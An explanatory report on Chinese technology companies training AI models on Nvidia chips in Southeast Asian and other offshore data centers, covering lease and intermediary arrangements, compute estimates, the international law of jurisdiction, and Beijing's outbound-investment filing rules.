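# Beijing's legal and practical reach over Chinese companies' AI training abroad

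## How Chinese companies train AI models abroad

Chinese technology companies train some of their artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers outside mainland China, mostly in Southeast Asia. They do this to use chips from the American company Nvidia, whose best products the United States does not allow into China. The best-known examples are Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Offshore compute means AI chips located outside mainland China and used by a company whose parent or controllers are in China. American export law applies to these chips wherever they go. How much the Chinese government can find out about this training, and whether it could stop it or attach conditions, depends a good deal on how the company has arranged it.

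### What a training run needs

Training is a long calculation in which a program feeds data to a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running the model for users, called inference, is a separate job and can happen somewhere else.

To train an AI model, a company needs chips, code, staff and data such as text, images or video. The staff prepare the data, start the training run and fix it when it fails. An ordinary AI server holds eight chips and Nvidia's newer racks hold 72, so a count of "systems" can differ from a count of chips by a factor of eight or 72. Only the chips have to stay in one place. Engineers can often work from China, and the company can send data and code to the chips over a network or carry them on drives in a suitcase.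 It can bring the trained model's weights back the same way.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. During training, chips reach perhaps 40 percent of their rated speed.

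### Why the training moved

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading training chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with about the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and a year later Washington barred those as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates that their successor, the H20, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200. Washington restricted the H20 too in April 2025. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that training abroad rose steadily after that, according to its November 2025 report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

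In December 2025, the Trump administration said it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Chinese authorities responded by asking large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reported. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the policy change. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation remains off limits. A company that wants tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips has therefore had reason to look abroad, and Beijing's preference for Chinese hardware at home has strengthened that reason.

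Using those chips abroad was lawful for years because American rules dealt with the sale and shipment of hardware. A seller needed a licence to send an advanced chip to China, but the owner of a chip in Malaysia did not generally need one to rent it to a Chinese customer. According to Grunewald, renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The Biden administration's broader AI diffusion rule would have limited chip purchases country by country and could have let Washington demand that buyers keep Chinese companies out. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, though it issued guidance warning American companies to take steps against the use of their chips for training Chinese models. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that chips cannot come into China,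 but "you can export your data to train your model". This remained the position until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access as well, Haslam (2026) reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Four arrangements

Chinese companies have reached offshore chips in several ways, which differ in ownership, in paperwork and in what has to leave China.

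| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who signs the contract | What crosses the border | Where the finished model goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned centre | The Chinese company, usually through a foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary, with builders, power suppliers and chip sellers | Capital, equipment, staff, data, code | Stays on the company's own servers, or returns to China by network |
| Leased capacity | A foreign cloud or data center company | Usually a foreign subsidiary of the Chinese company, for a long term | Rent, data, code | Returns by network, or stays abroad to serve foreign users |
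| Intermediary | A locally registered company that buys them for one Chinese customer | The intermediary buys the chips and rents the building; the customer's subsidiary buys computing from the intermediary | Deposits or loans, data, code | As with a lease, but from machines that the intermediary runs |
| Short rental | A foreign owner | A subsidiary, sometimes one created for the purpose | Data and code, on drives or by network, and sometimes engineers | Returns to China when the run ends |

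The last column is partly inference. Only for a short rental have reporters followed a model all the way home.

### The owned centre

Alibaba's cloud business builds data centers abroad on a large scale. In November 2026 it opened its sixth in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). The site is the third in a group that Alibaba launched in June in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Its Kuala Lumpur sites date back to 2017. Data centers like these mainly serve cloud customers, so they are an example of a Chinese company owning data centers abroad rather than of a known training run.

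ServerNews also reports that Alibaba is counting on substitutes for foreign AI chips. This fits the legal position, because a company headquartered in China fails Grunewald's test if it owns the chips, wherever the data centre is. Owning the data centre is the simplest of the four arrangements, but it gave Chinese companies less lawful access than the other three to the hardware they went abroad for.

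### Leased capacity

The usual solution has been to use someone else's chips. According to the Financial Times report, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies typically leased centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. The claim about Alibaba and ByteDance comes from the same two unnamed people, and neither company answered the newspaper's questions. The report names DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, as an exception because it trained at home on Nvidia chips it had collected before the bans. The report also says the companies may not move private data out of China, so they customize models for Chinese clients at home.

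A lease in Norway is better documented. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) draws on corporate filings by Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing. The customer, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's US listing documents did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring, but not ByteDance, as a significant customer. Without checking a corporate registry, someone reading the contract would have seen only a Singapore company renting servers in Norway from a British one. Nscale's Chinese business has since grown. It has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese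 firms* (2026), which summarizes another Financial Times report with unnamed sources.

ByteDance's reported deal with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-founded company, is many times larger than its lease in Norway. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Aolani would buy about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia B200 chips and install them in Malaysia for ByteDance's research and development. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) puts the deployment at "some 500" Blackwell chips in one sentence and at 36,000 in the next. The smaller figure must refer to racks, because 500 chips would cost $5 million each, while 500 of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72 chips each, would contain 36,000. That works out to roughly $70,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment.

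It is less clear whether all 36,000 chips are running, so the figure is best read as the number planned. In March an Aolani spokesperson said the company was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4% of the deal's value. In September Aolani (2026) announced that 22,000 more chips, due in early 2027, would bring its total to "over 48,000". That means it had previously deployed or ordered about 26,000 chips for all its customers, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. ByteDance's order may have shrunk by then, part of it may still have been to come, or Aolani may count differently from the Journal's sources.

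The deal is also a borderline example of its category. Aolani advertises its services to companies and institutions across Southeast Asia, and in October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). This suggests that Aolani is an ordinary cloud company with one very large Chinese customer. If a single customer accounted for most of its chips, it would be hard to distinguish from an intermediary.

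### The intermediary

The clearest case of an intermediary is Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company wholly owned by Megaspeed International of Singapore. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL (recounted in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The group's utility company, YTL Power, denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said that it complies with Malaysian law and American trade controls (SoyaCincau, 2026, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*).

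Reuters has since reviewed internal Megaspeed records that show how such a chain is organized, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) sets out the main entries. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that bought computing services from Megaspeed. Speedmatrix ordered the machines, largely from Aivres, a California firm that has ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur and is also the supplier in the Aolani deal. A seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL DC South covered space and 96 megawatts of power. Speedmatrix leased another 18 megawatts from the Singapore operator DayOne. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) cites unnamed Bloomberg sources as saying that DayOne is now ending that contract because Washington has blacklisted its tenant. DayOne began as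 the international arm of GDS, which still owns a quarter of it.

The records do not show which machines served which customer, but two of Speedmatrix's orders match agreements with Apex. One agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules", and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips, for $547 million. Another agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). That is exactly the capacity of 249 Blackwell racks with 72 chips each, rated at 180 petaflops per rack in the number format common in training. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules of the GB300, a Blackwell product. The matches suggest that Speedmatrix bought at least these two batches with Alibaba in mind. Together the batches contain about 36,000 chips, if the servers held the usual eight. The matches also show that "module" can mean an eight-chip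 server in one entry and a 72-chip rack in another.

Alibaba seems to have provided much more money than rent alone. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. Speedmatrix's own price for a GB300 module was $3.2 million, or $3.8 million with added components. On those figures, the customer was advancing roughly the full cost of the hardware. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a financing link between the two groups through their Singapore and Malaysian units. Grunewald notes press reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba did not own the chips on paper, but Grunewald remarks that it looks almost as if it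 did.

The $13.3 billion total in the records includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who ultimately used all the equipment. Megaspeed also rented chips to other Chinese companies, so the description "single-customer intermediary" is only approximately right.

### The short rental

The fourth arrangement became known through one case. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded their data, planned to build the model there, and later took the results home.

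The developer's staff in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data had left. They chose to move the data on drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months. That estimate is plausible for an ordinary connection, since the 80 terabytes they carried would take about 74 days to send at 100 megabits per second. A dedicated line ten times as fast would take about a week, so a company with one might not need to carry drives. On an earlier trip, the engineers had packed all the drives in one suitcase. This time they split them among four to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

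Between the trips, the developer changed the company through which it dealt with the data center. In July 2024 it had used a Singapore subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit more strictly who was using their chips, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The Journal's account of the trip comes from unnamed people, and the details of the Malaysian company come from a corporate registry document. Asked about the reports, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Beijing requires Chinese firms to follow local laws, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

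Many retellings inflate the amount of data. TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* puts it at 4.8 petabytes and attributes the figure to the Journal, but the Journal reported that the drives held 80 terabytes in total. Four people carried 15 drives each, so each of the 60 drives held about 1.3 terabytes, which is an ordinary amount. The larger figure comes from counting 80 terabytes for every drive (60 times 80 is 4,800), but no hard disk on sale in 2025 held even 40 terabytes.

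The data brought back was far smaller, at several hundred gigabytes including the model's weights. That is enough for a model with more than a hundred billion weights at the usual two bytes each, and it would fit on one of the drives taken abroad.

The run was small compared with the leases. If each of the 300 servers held eight H100-class chips, the developer had 2,400 chips, and a month of training at 40 percent of rated speed would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Aolani plan's 36,000 B200 chips could do more than thirty times as much in the same month. A small developer can still do serious work this way without leaving behind a building or a long contract.

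### How much capacity Chinese companies use

Nobody has published a count of the chips Chinese companies use abroad. The large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. In August 2026, the American export control agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The few existing estimates are in H100-equivalents, which express different chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

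The most recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in October 2026. The institute attributes about 24 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing to chips they use remotely abroad, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). It expected this remote capacity to reach 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, out of 4.6 million in all, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

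ChinaTalk arrived at nearly the same number earlier in the year, estimating 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It listed the clusters known from press reports and tender documents, gave each a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered capacity, and drew at random from those ranges 200,000 times. The biggest unknown on the list was a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker than it looks, since they refer to different dates and differ widely on China's total, which ChinaTalk put at 2.8 million. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave no central figure, only bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million.

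Published numbers account for about 250,000 of the estimated one million H100-equivalents, assuming that every chip Megaspeed imported matches an H100 and serves Chinese customers. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. The Aolani plan adds 90,000 H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, and Nscale's deals in Norway and Indonesia add about 20,000. The remaining 750,000 or so comes from clusters of less certain size and allowances for what reporters have missed. One million is the best current figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

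The figure also covers all uses. Chinese companies serve foreign customers from the same data centers, and none of these estimates separates that work from training. ChinaTalk doubts that much of the capacity can support large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending signals over distance. As one of its readers pointed out, the distance to China is a poor reason for doubt, because the heavy traffic in training is between chips inside a cluster. A better reason is that a million H100-equivalents spread across dozens of buildings cannot easily work on one model.

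The forecast for 2027 is already out of date because it assumed that the trend before the November rule would continue. Chinese AI companies had expected a restriction. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad days before the restriction appeared (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

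## What counts as jurisdiction, knowledge and control

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to make rules and enforce them. International law treats these as separate powers and restricts enforcement far more than rule-making. A Chinese ministry can lawfully forbid a company to train a model in Malaysia, but it can't send officials there to switch off the servers.

### Making rules and enforcing them

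The classic statement of the difference is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the Lotus case. The French steamship Lotus had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people, and France objected when Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The court sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not use its power inside another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but that within its own territory it has wide freedom to apply its laws to things people have done abroad.

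Serdy (2026) notes that the judgment is now almost universally disapproved of, but the ban on acting in another state's territory is still the law. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) describes the ban as a general limit. Lawyers disagree about whether a state needs a recognized ground to regulate conduct abroad or may do so whenever nothing forbids it. Oxman writes that on either view, the state must show a sufficient connection to what it regulates.

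The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six accepted connections, four of which matter here:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate people, property and activity within its borders. Engineers in Beijing who direct a training run in Johor are in China, even though the chips are not.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. China's Export Control Law uses both territory and nationality. According to China Justice Observer, it covers transfers out of China and also transfers by Chinese citizens and companies to foreigners, even when nothing crosses a border.
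- **Effects at home.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its territory. This ground causes the most argument in economic matters, because business in one country can affect many others.
- **National security.** A state may regulate what foreigners do abroad if they direct it against the state's security or a few similar interests. Espionage and counterfeiting are the standard examples.

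China's Data Security Law draws on the last two of these grounds. It applies to data processing abroad that would harm China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organizations (Reed Smith, 2021). Beijing rarely needs those grounds to reach a Chinese company's own training run, since territory and nationality usually suffice. It would need them to reach a foreign landlord with no Chinese owner, staff or assets, and its claim would be weaker.

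Several states can have a valid claim to jurisdiction at once, and customary international law has no rule for deciding whose claim takes priority. Malaysia, for example, has jurisdiction over a data center in Johor because the building is there. China objects to some American claims of jurisdiction, and in April 2026 it introduced measures against what it considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026).

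### Why Beijing works through the parent

A state may not carry out a governmental act in another country without that country's consent. A Chinese official would therefore need Malaysia's permission to count chips in a Johor data center under Chinese law. Beijing could ask for it, and its new outbound-investment regulation provides for law-enforcement cooperation with other countries. China holds other states to the same limit. Its Data Security Law requires a company to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

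States sometimes break this rule. Oxman mentions several abductions, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) lists enforcement abroad among Beijing's efforts to apply its laws outside its borders. But covert action is a poor way to supervise data centers, and Beijing can more easily give the order to the parent company in China.

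Order 837, a regulation of the State Council (China's cabinet), took effect on July 1, 2026. It requires investors to cooperate with inspections and lets officials order an investor to end a prohibited investment and dispose of its shares and assets. An investor that disobeys faces a fine of 0.5 to 1 percent of the investment, and the managers responsible face fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). On a $1 billion data center, the company's fine would be at most $10 million. A forced sale or a ban on investing abroad, which can last three years, would hurt the company more.

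Every official step takes place in China. The parent then uses its rights as a shareholder to replace the subsidiary's directors or have them end a lease, which looks like an ordinary business decision in Singapore. If the directors refused, the parent would have to rely on those rights in a Singapore court. The Chinese order would be of little use there, because courts rarely apply other countries' administrative law.

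How far control extends in practice therefore depends on ownership. A Chinese customer that only buys computing from an intermediary can stop paying and withdraw its staff and data. But unless it has other rights, such as security for a loan, it can't dismiss the intermediary's directors, who may rent the same chips to someone else.

Host countries may object even to orders that go through a parent company. When the United States tried to control exports by the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, other governments protested, and some passed laws forbidding their nationals to cooperate. Washington suspended some of its extraterritorial laws after protests from European and Latin American states. A private instruction from Beijing to a company's headquarters would give a host government less to protest about, and that government might never learn of it.

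### A Cayman parent and a Singapore tenant

The parent company is often incorporated outside China, though the discussion so far has assumed it is Chinese. ByteDance's top company, for example, is in the Cayman Islands, according to a corporate chart that Fortune (2023) described.

Winston & Strawn's *Understanding China's Variable Interest Entities* explains how founders usually build such a chain. Each founder sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands. These companies become the first shareholders of a Cayman Islands company, which takes in foreign investors' money. The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a company in mainland China.

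Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, including many internet services, so a separate mainland company holds the licences. The group controls that company through contracts instead of shares, an arrangement called a variable interest entity (defined more fully in Li, 2023). To rent servers abroad, the group can add a Singapore subsidiary under the Cayman company.

| Part of the chain | Chinese in law? | What is usually there |
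|---|---|---|
| Founders | Yes, if they are Chinese citizens; investment rules also look at residence | Voting control |
| Cayman holding company | Not by incorporation; arguably yes if its headquarters are in China | The board and investors' money |
| Hong Kong company | Part of China, but mainland investment rules treat money sent there much like money sent abroad | Shares in the mainland company |
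| Foreign-owned mainland company | Yes | Engineers and research |
| Mainland company held by contract | Yes | Licences and some mainland revenue |
| Singapore subsidiary | No | The server lease and some foreign revenue |

International law does not settle the nationality of such a group. Oxman explains that many common-law countries look at where a company was incorporated, and many civil-law countries at where it has its seat. For some purposes, a state may also claim a company because the people who control it are there. In the Barcelona Traction case, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had no standing in a dispute over a company incorporated in Canada, even though most of the shareholders were Belgian. But the case concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring claims against another state for its nationals, and it restricts states less when they want to regulate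 a company than when they bring such claims.

Chinese investment rules are also hard to apply to this corporate chain. The *Measures for the Administration of Overseas Investment of Enterprises* (2017), issued by China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), apply to a mainland company that invests abroad directly or through a foreign company it controls. But here the Cayman company controls both the mainland companies and the Singapore subsidiary, so on a literal reading the subsidiary's spending is not a mainland company's investment.

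The founder can close that gap, because the 2017 rules also cover a person in China who invests through a foreign company that he or she controls. Control means holding more than half the votes, or being able to dominate matters such as finance, staffing and technology without a majority. The rules can therefore cover the Singapore subsidiary's investments if the founder lives in Shanghai and holds most of the votes, but they may not if the founder has reduced that stake or left China.

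Order 837 goes further by explicitly including individual residents of China as investors, although officials have yet to write the detailed rules for them. Chambers' *Quick Review on the State Council's New Outbound Investment Regulation* stresses that the order also covers indirect acquisitions, which could include those made through chains of shell companies. 于, 解 and 黄 (2026) warn in *当对外投资监管延伸至个人* that it may even cover companies held by Chinese passport holders who settled in Singapore years ago. The Japanese trade-control organization CISTEC (2026) lists Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, among the events that preceded the order.

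Beijing can also write a rule that disregards the Cayman company, as its securities regulator did for share listings. According to Mayer Brown (2023), a foreign listing counts as a Chinese company's indirect listing if it meets two tests. First, mainland companies must account for at least half of the group's revenue, profit, total assets or net assets. Second, the main business or offices must be in the mainland, or most senior managers must be Chinese citizens or live there. Officials are to judge by substance over form. International law would not stop Beijing from writing a similar test for training runs.

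MiniMax, an AI developer listed in Hong Kong, shows where the people and money in such a group can be. Its listing document describes a Cayman parent, subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing that develop its models, and two in Singapore that operate products. Before the company listed in January 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, held a large majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. MiniMax controlled one Shanghai company by contract until June 2025, when it moved the licensed business elsewhere and bought the company outright.

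MiniMax earned 73 percent of its revenue outside mainland China, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If one of its Singapore subsidiaries leased servers, it could sign the contract as a foreign company and pay with foreign earnings. Beijing would have little power over that money but a great deal over the headquarters and research staff in China, whatever the parent company's nationality.

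Contracts can shift power inside a group as well. Jack Ma then owned only about 5 percent of Alibaba, but Fried and Kamar argued that he could dominate its board through his control of another company, Ant Group, and could threaten licences that Alibaba held by contract. Officials who relied on a shareholder list could address their order to the wrong person.

### Four facts and three acts

Knowing about a training run means knowing up to four facts: that a cluster of chips exists, how large it is, who really uses it, and what that user is training. Different people know different facts. A power company can tell that a large data center exists, and a chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, but neither necessarily knows which customer the tenant is serving.

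Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show that a chipmaker's sales records may not identify the final user of its chips. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed's internal records revealed the link between particular machines and Alibaba.

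Outsiders find it even harder to learn what a cluster is training, because the same chips can train a new model one month and serve customers the next. A Chinese developer's engineers know, and many of them work in China. Beijing may therefore learn more by questioning staff at headquarters than by inspecting the data center.

Control means preventing a training run, stopping it, or setting conditions on it. To prevent a run, officials must refuse permission or warn the company off before it starts. To stop one, they must reach someone who can halt it in time. A run on a few hundred rented servers may last only a month, and the NDRC's rules allow 20 working days after a project's completion to file the completion report, so phoning the founder would be faster than waiting for the report.

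Beijing would need the most knowledge to enforce conditions on training abroad. If it allowed only training runs below a certain number of FLOP, for example, it would need to know how many chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently. Without logs from the run, officials would have to rely on what the company told them.

Officials can know about a project without controlling how it is used. If a mainland company files a plan for a $400 million data center in Johor, for example, and the plan raises no legal or security objection, the NDRC must issue a notice of record within seven working days. The agency then knows that the project exists and roughly how large it will be. It may follow up with online monitoring, interviews, letters or random inspections, but it may never check this particular project. In that case, the company can later use the chips for a training run that no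 official has considered.

Beijing can also control training abroad without knowing where it takes place. If Beijing told every large AI company to stop training abroad, those that obeyed would shut down their runs, even in data centers that no official had heard of. Similarly, Beijing didn't need a list of technology companies' foreign clusters to ask them to consider domestic chips first.

Such an order works only on companies that obey it or fear being reported. The 2017 rules let Chinese embassies and consulates, and any member of the public, report violations, and a competitor or former employee might know enough to do so.

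## What outbound-investment filings tell Beijing

A Chinese company that invests abroad deals with three agencies. The NDRC examines the project, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) examines the foreign company that will carry it out, and the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) tracks the money leaving China. A few projects need approval, which officials decide on after studying the plan. Most need a record, which officials issue within days unless they object. In some cases the company only has to send a report.

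The rules changed twice in 2026. The State Council announced Order 837 on June 1, effective in July, and the NDRC replaced its 2017 measures with new ones on December 1. An NDRC official told Xinhua that the new measures broadly continue the old ones. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) reports that the agency kept the main distinctions between projects. The 2017 procedure is therefore still a good guide to how a filing works, although deadlines and other details may have changed.

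### From the NDRC to the bank

The NDRC's 2017 measures defined investment as acquiring ownership, control, management rights or "other relevant rights and interests" abroad. A company could do this by contributing assets or by providing financing or a guarantee. Building a data center clearly qualified, because the measures listed constructing fixed assets and creating a foreign company as examples. The company had to complete its filing before it put anything into the project.

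Sensitive projects needed approval. These were projects in countries that were at war or had no diplomatic relations with China, and those in industries such as arms, cross-border water resources and news media. The NDRC could also list other industries that Chinese policy restricted. In 2017 the State Council said it would limit purchases of foreign real estate, hotels and sports clubs but encourage deals in infrastructure and new technology, according to China Daily's *China releases guidelines to regulate outbound private investment*. The measures did not name data centers as a sensitive industry, so an ordinary one in Malaysia or Singapore needed only a record filing.

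The NDRC in Beijing handled filings for projects of $300 million or more, and provincial offices handled smaller ones. Companies managed by the central government filed in Beijing whatever the amount. The new measures keep this division. Under the 2017 measures, the investment total included equipment, technology, loans and guarantees as well as cash, so a company could not get below the threshold by shipping servers instead of sending money.

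Officials could refuse to record a project that broke a law or treaty, threatened national security or went against "the relevant plan or policy". If Beijing adopted a policy of training large models at home, wording this broad would let officials refuse a training center abroad without a new law. They could also classify such centers as sensitive, which under the 2017 measures would have required approval for every one, whatever its size and even if a foreign subsidiary was paying. Order 837 supports this option, because it has the NDRC and MOFCOM decide which investments abroad to encourage, restrict or prohibit.

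The second filing goes to MOFCOM or its provincial counterpart. MOFCOM's *Administrative Measures on Outbound Investment* (2014) define investment more narrowly than the NDRC's rules do. In the official Chinese text, a company invests when it comes to own a non-financial enterprise abroad or acquires rights in one. Buying servers counts only if the buyer also sets up a company or buys into one. MOFCOM's list of sensitive industries also differs from the NDRC's, and includes industries that involve exporting restricted technology. A developer that contributed controlled AI technology to a Malaysian subsidiary might therefore need MOFCOM's approval for a project that the NDRC considered routine.

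Under MOFCOM's *Interim Measures for the Reporting of Outbound Investments* (2018), issued jointly with SAFE and five other agencies, shell companies are not supposed to hide where the money ends up. In the Chinese text, the filing concerns the company in the place where the money finally pays for construction or operations. If a Hangzhou company sends money through Hong Kong and Singapore to build in Johor, the filing should therefore name the Johor company. MOFCOM collects the information that the different agencies receive, but the NDRC did not co-issue the rule, so MOFCOM may lack the NDRC's information about a project's size.

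In the last step, a bank registers the investment on SAFE's behalf and sends the funds. SAFE's rules on direct investment abroad date from 2009, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). The 2017 measures required banks, customs and SAFE to refuse service to any project that lacked the necessary approval or record. This is the strongest check in the procedure because no inspector has to discover anything, but it works only when money or goods leave China.

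After the transfer, the company still had to update the filing before moving the project, making a major change to its content or size, or raising or cutting the investment by 20 percent or $100 million. It had five working days to report a serious setback, such as a major loss of assets or damage to China's relations with the host country. The NDRC could send an inquiry letter about a "major event", and the company had to answer in writing by the letter's deadline.

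### Chips, numbers and purpose

The text of the 2017 measures did not require a company to state the type or number of chips in a data center, or whether it would train models there. An application for approval had to give the project's name, destination, cost, "main content and size" and effect on national security. To record a project, a company filled in a standard form. The NDRC released 23 new sets of forms on November 26, 2026. The official summaries of the new measures do not mention chips or computing power.

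If a filing gives a data center's electrical capacity in megawatts, an engineer can estimate how many chips the building could power, but can't tell from that figure how many the company has installed or whether they came from Nvidia or Huawei. A description such as "cloud data center" also reveals little about how the building is used, because it could cover AI training as well as customer services.

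Officials can ask for more than the filings contain. Inquiry letters under the 2017 measures had no fixed list of questions, so the NDRC could have asked in one how many chips a center held and what they were being used for. It would first have needed some reason to think that a major event had occurred.

### Money that is already abroad

Large technology companies can build with money they earn outside China, which the 2017 measures regulated much more lightly. If a mainland company made a non-sensitive investment through a foreign subsidiary, it had to notify the NDRC only when the amount reached $300 million, by submitting a form before the project started. The NDRC had five working days to point out missing information, but the measures did not provide for it to approve or refuse the project.

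The parent did not have to send the form for investments below $300 million. A Singapore subsidiary could spend $250 million of its own revenue on a data center in Johor without notifying the NDRC, while a parent in Hangzhou that sent $2.5 million from China for a small office had to file for a record. The NDRC could make the parent suspend any investment abroad that threatened national security, but it would have had to learn about the Johor project some other way.

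If the group's parent is a Cayman company, officials also have to determine who the investor is before they can object to a missing filing.

### What the 2026 rules add

Order 837 ranks above the ministries' rules and prevails where they conflict, Charltons notes. The order did not itself change the procedure for approvals and records, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026).

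The largest addition is a security review led by the NDRC and MOFCOM. The State Council's order applies the review to investments that affect or may affect national security, and to later sales or transfers of the assets. It sets no minimum amount, timetable or list of industries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026), believes it may cover deals made entirely outside China, wherever the companies are incorporated. Beijing had already blocked one such deal, Meta's purchase of Manus, in April.

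Besides indirect acquisitions, the order covers money already abroad, because Article 33 includes the reinvestment of assets from earlier foreign investments. Henry Wang, a business consultant in Singapore, says in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) that regulators want to see where funds abroad go and which profits companies reinvest. But the order leaves the procedure for reinvestment to other rules.

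Article 13 bars a company investing abroad from transferring prohibited technology or data by sending technical staff, giving guidance from China or training people across the border. Transferring restricted technology requires permission. A record for a data center in Johor therefore doesn't allow the company to send engineers there with controlled know-how.

The NDRC's new measures count individual residents as investors, as Order 837 does, and introduce an annual report on foreign investments. *China's NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules* (Chu, 2026) describes it as a report on sensitive investments, but the NDRC official mentioned no such limit. If it also covers ordinary projects, the NDRC will receive a report on a data center every year, whereas the 2017 measures required no regular reports after the completion report.

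For a few projects that involve large sums and affect China's relations with another country, companies must now also report at the planning stage. A very large AI data center in Malaysia could qualify, given Washington's interest in the chips there. The new measures improve the reporting of reinvestment abroad. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) refers to "large overseas reinvestment projects", so smaller ones may still go unreported.

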